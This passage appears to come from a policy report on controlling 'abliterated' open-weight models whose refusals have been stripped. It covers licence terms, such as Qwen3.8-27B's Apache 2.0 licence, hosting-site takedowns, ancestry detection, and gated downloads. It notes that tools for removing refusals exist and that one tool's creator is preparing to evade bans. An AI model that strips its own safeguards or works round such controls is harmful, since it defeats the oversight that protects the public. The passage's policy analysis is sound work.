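A developer can also restrict how people use the model through its licence. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) warns that models described as open come with widely varying terms and restrictions on use. A company with customers and assets has good reason to obey those terms, but an anonymous fraudster who is already breaking the criminal law has little reason to, and the developer can't see what that person does with a downloaded copy.

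A licence that bans harmful versions at least gives the developer grounds to ask a website to remove them. Alibaba largely gave up this option for Qwen3.8-27B by choosing the Apache 2.0 licence.

Hosting sites have more practical power, since most people get their models from a few of them. According to NPR, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review commissioned by the British government, says that sites such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained for harmful purposes. That rule is hard to apply to abliterated models because they also have legitimate uses. Security researchers use them in their work, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots.

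Casper and colleagues add that these sites struggle to find and remove models that break their existing rules. Software that infers a model's ancestry from its weights could help them find renamed copies. But if Hugging Face removed 99% of 6,000 altered models, 60 would remain, and people could upload the removed ones to other sites. The creator of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that he is already preparing for such a ban.

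Removing altered models would still make them harder for someone acting on impulse to find. A site could get much of the same benefit by leaving the models out of its search results and requiring an account and a stated purpose to download them. Security researchers could then still use them.
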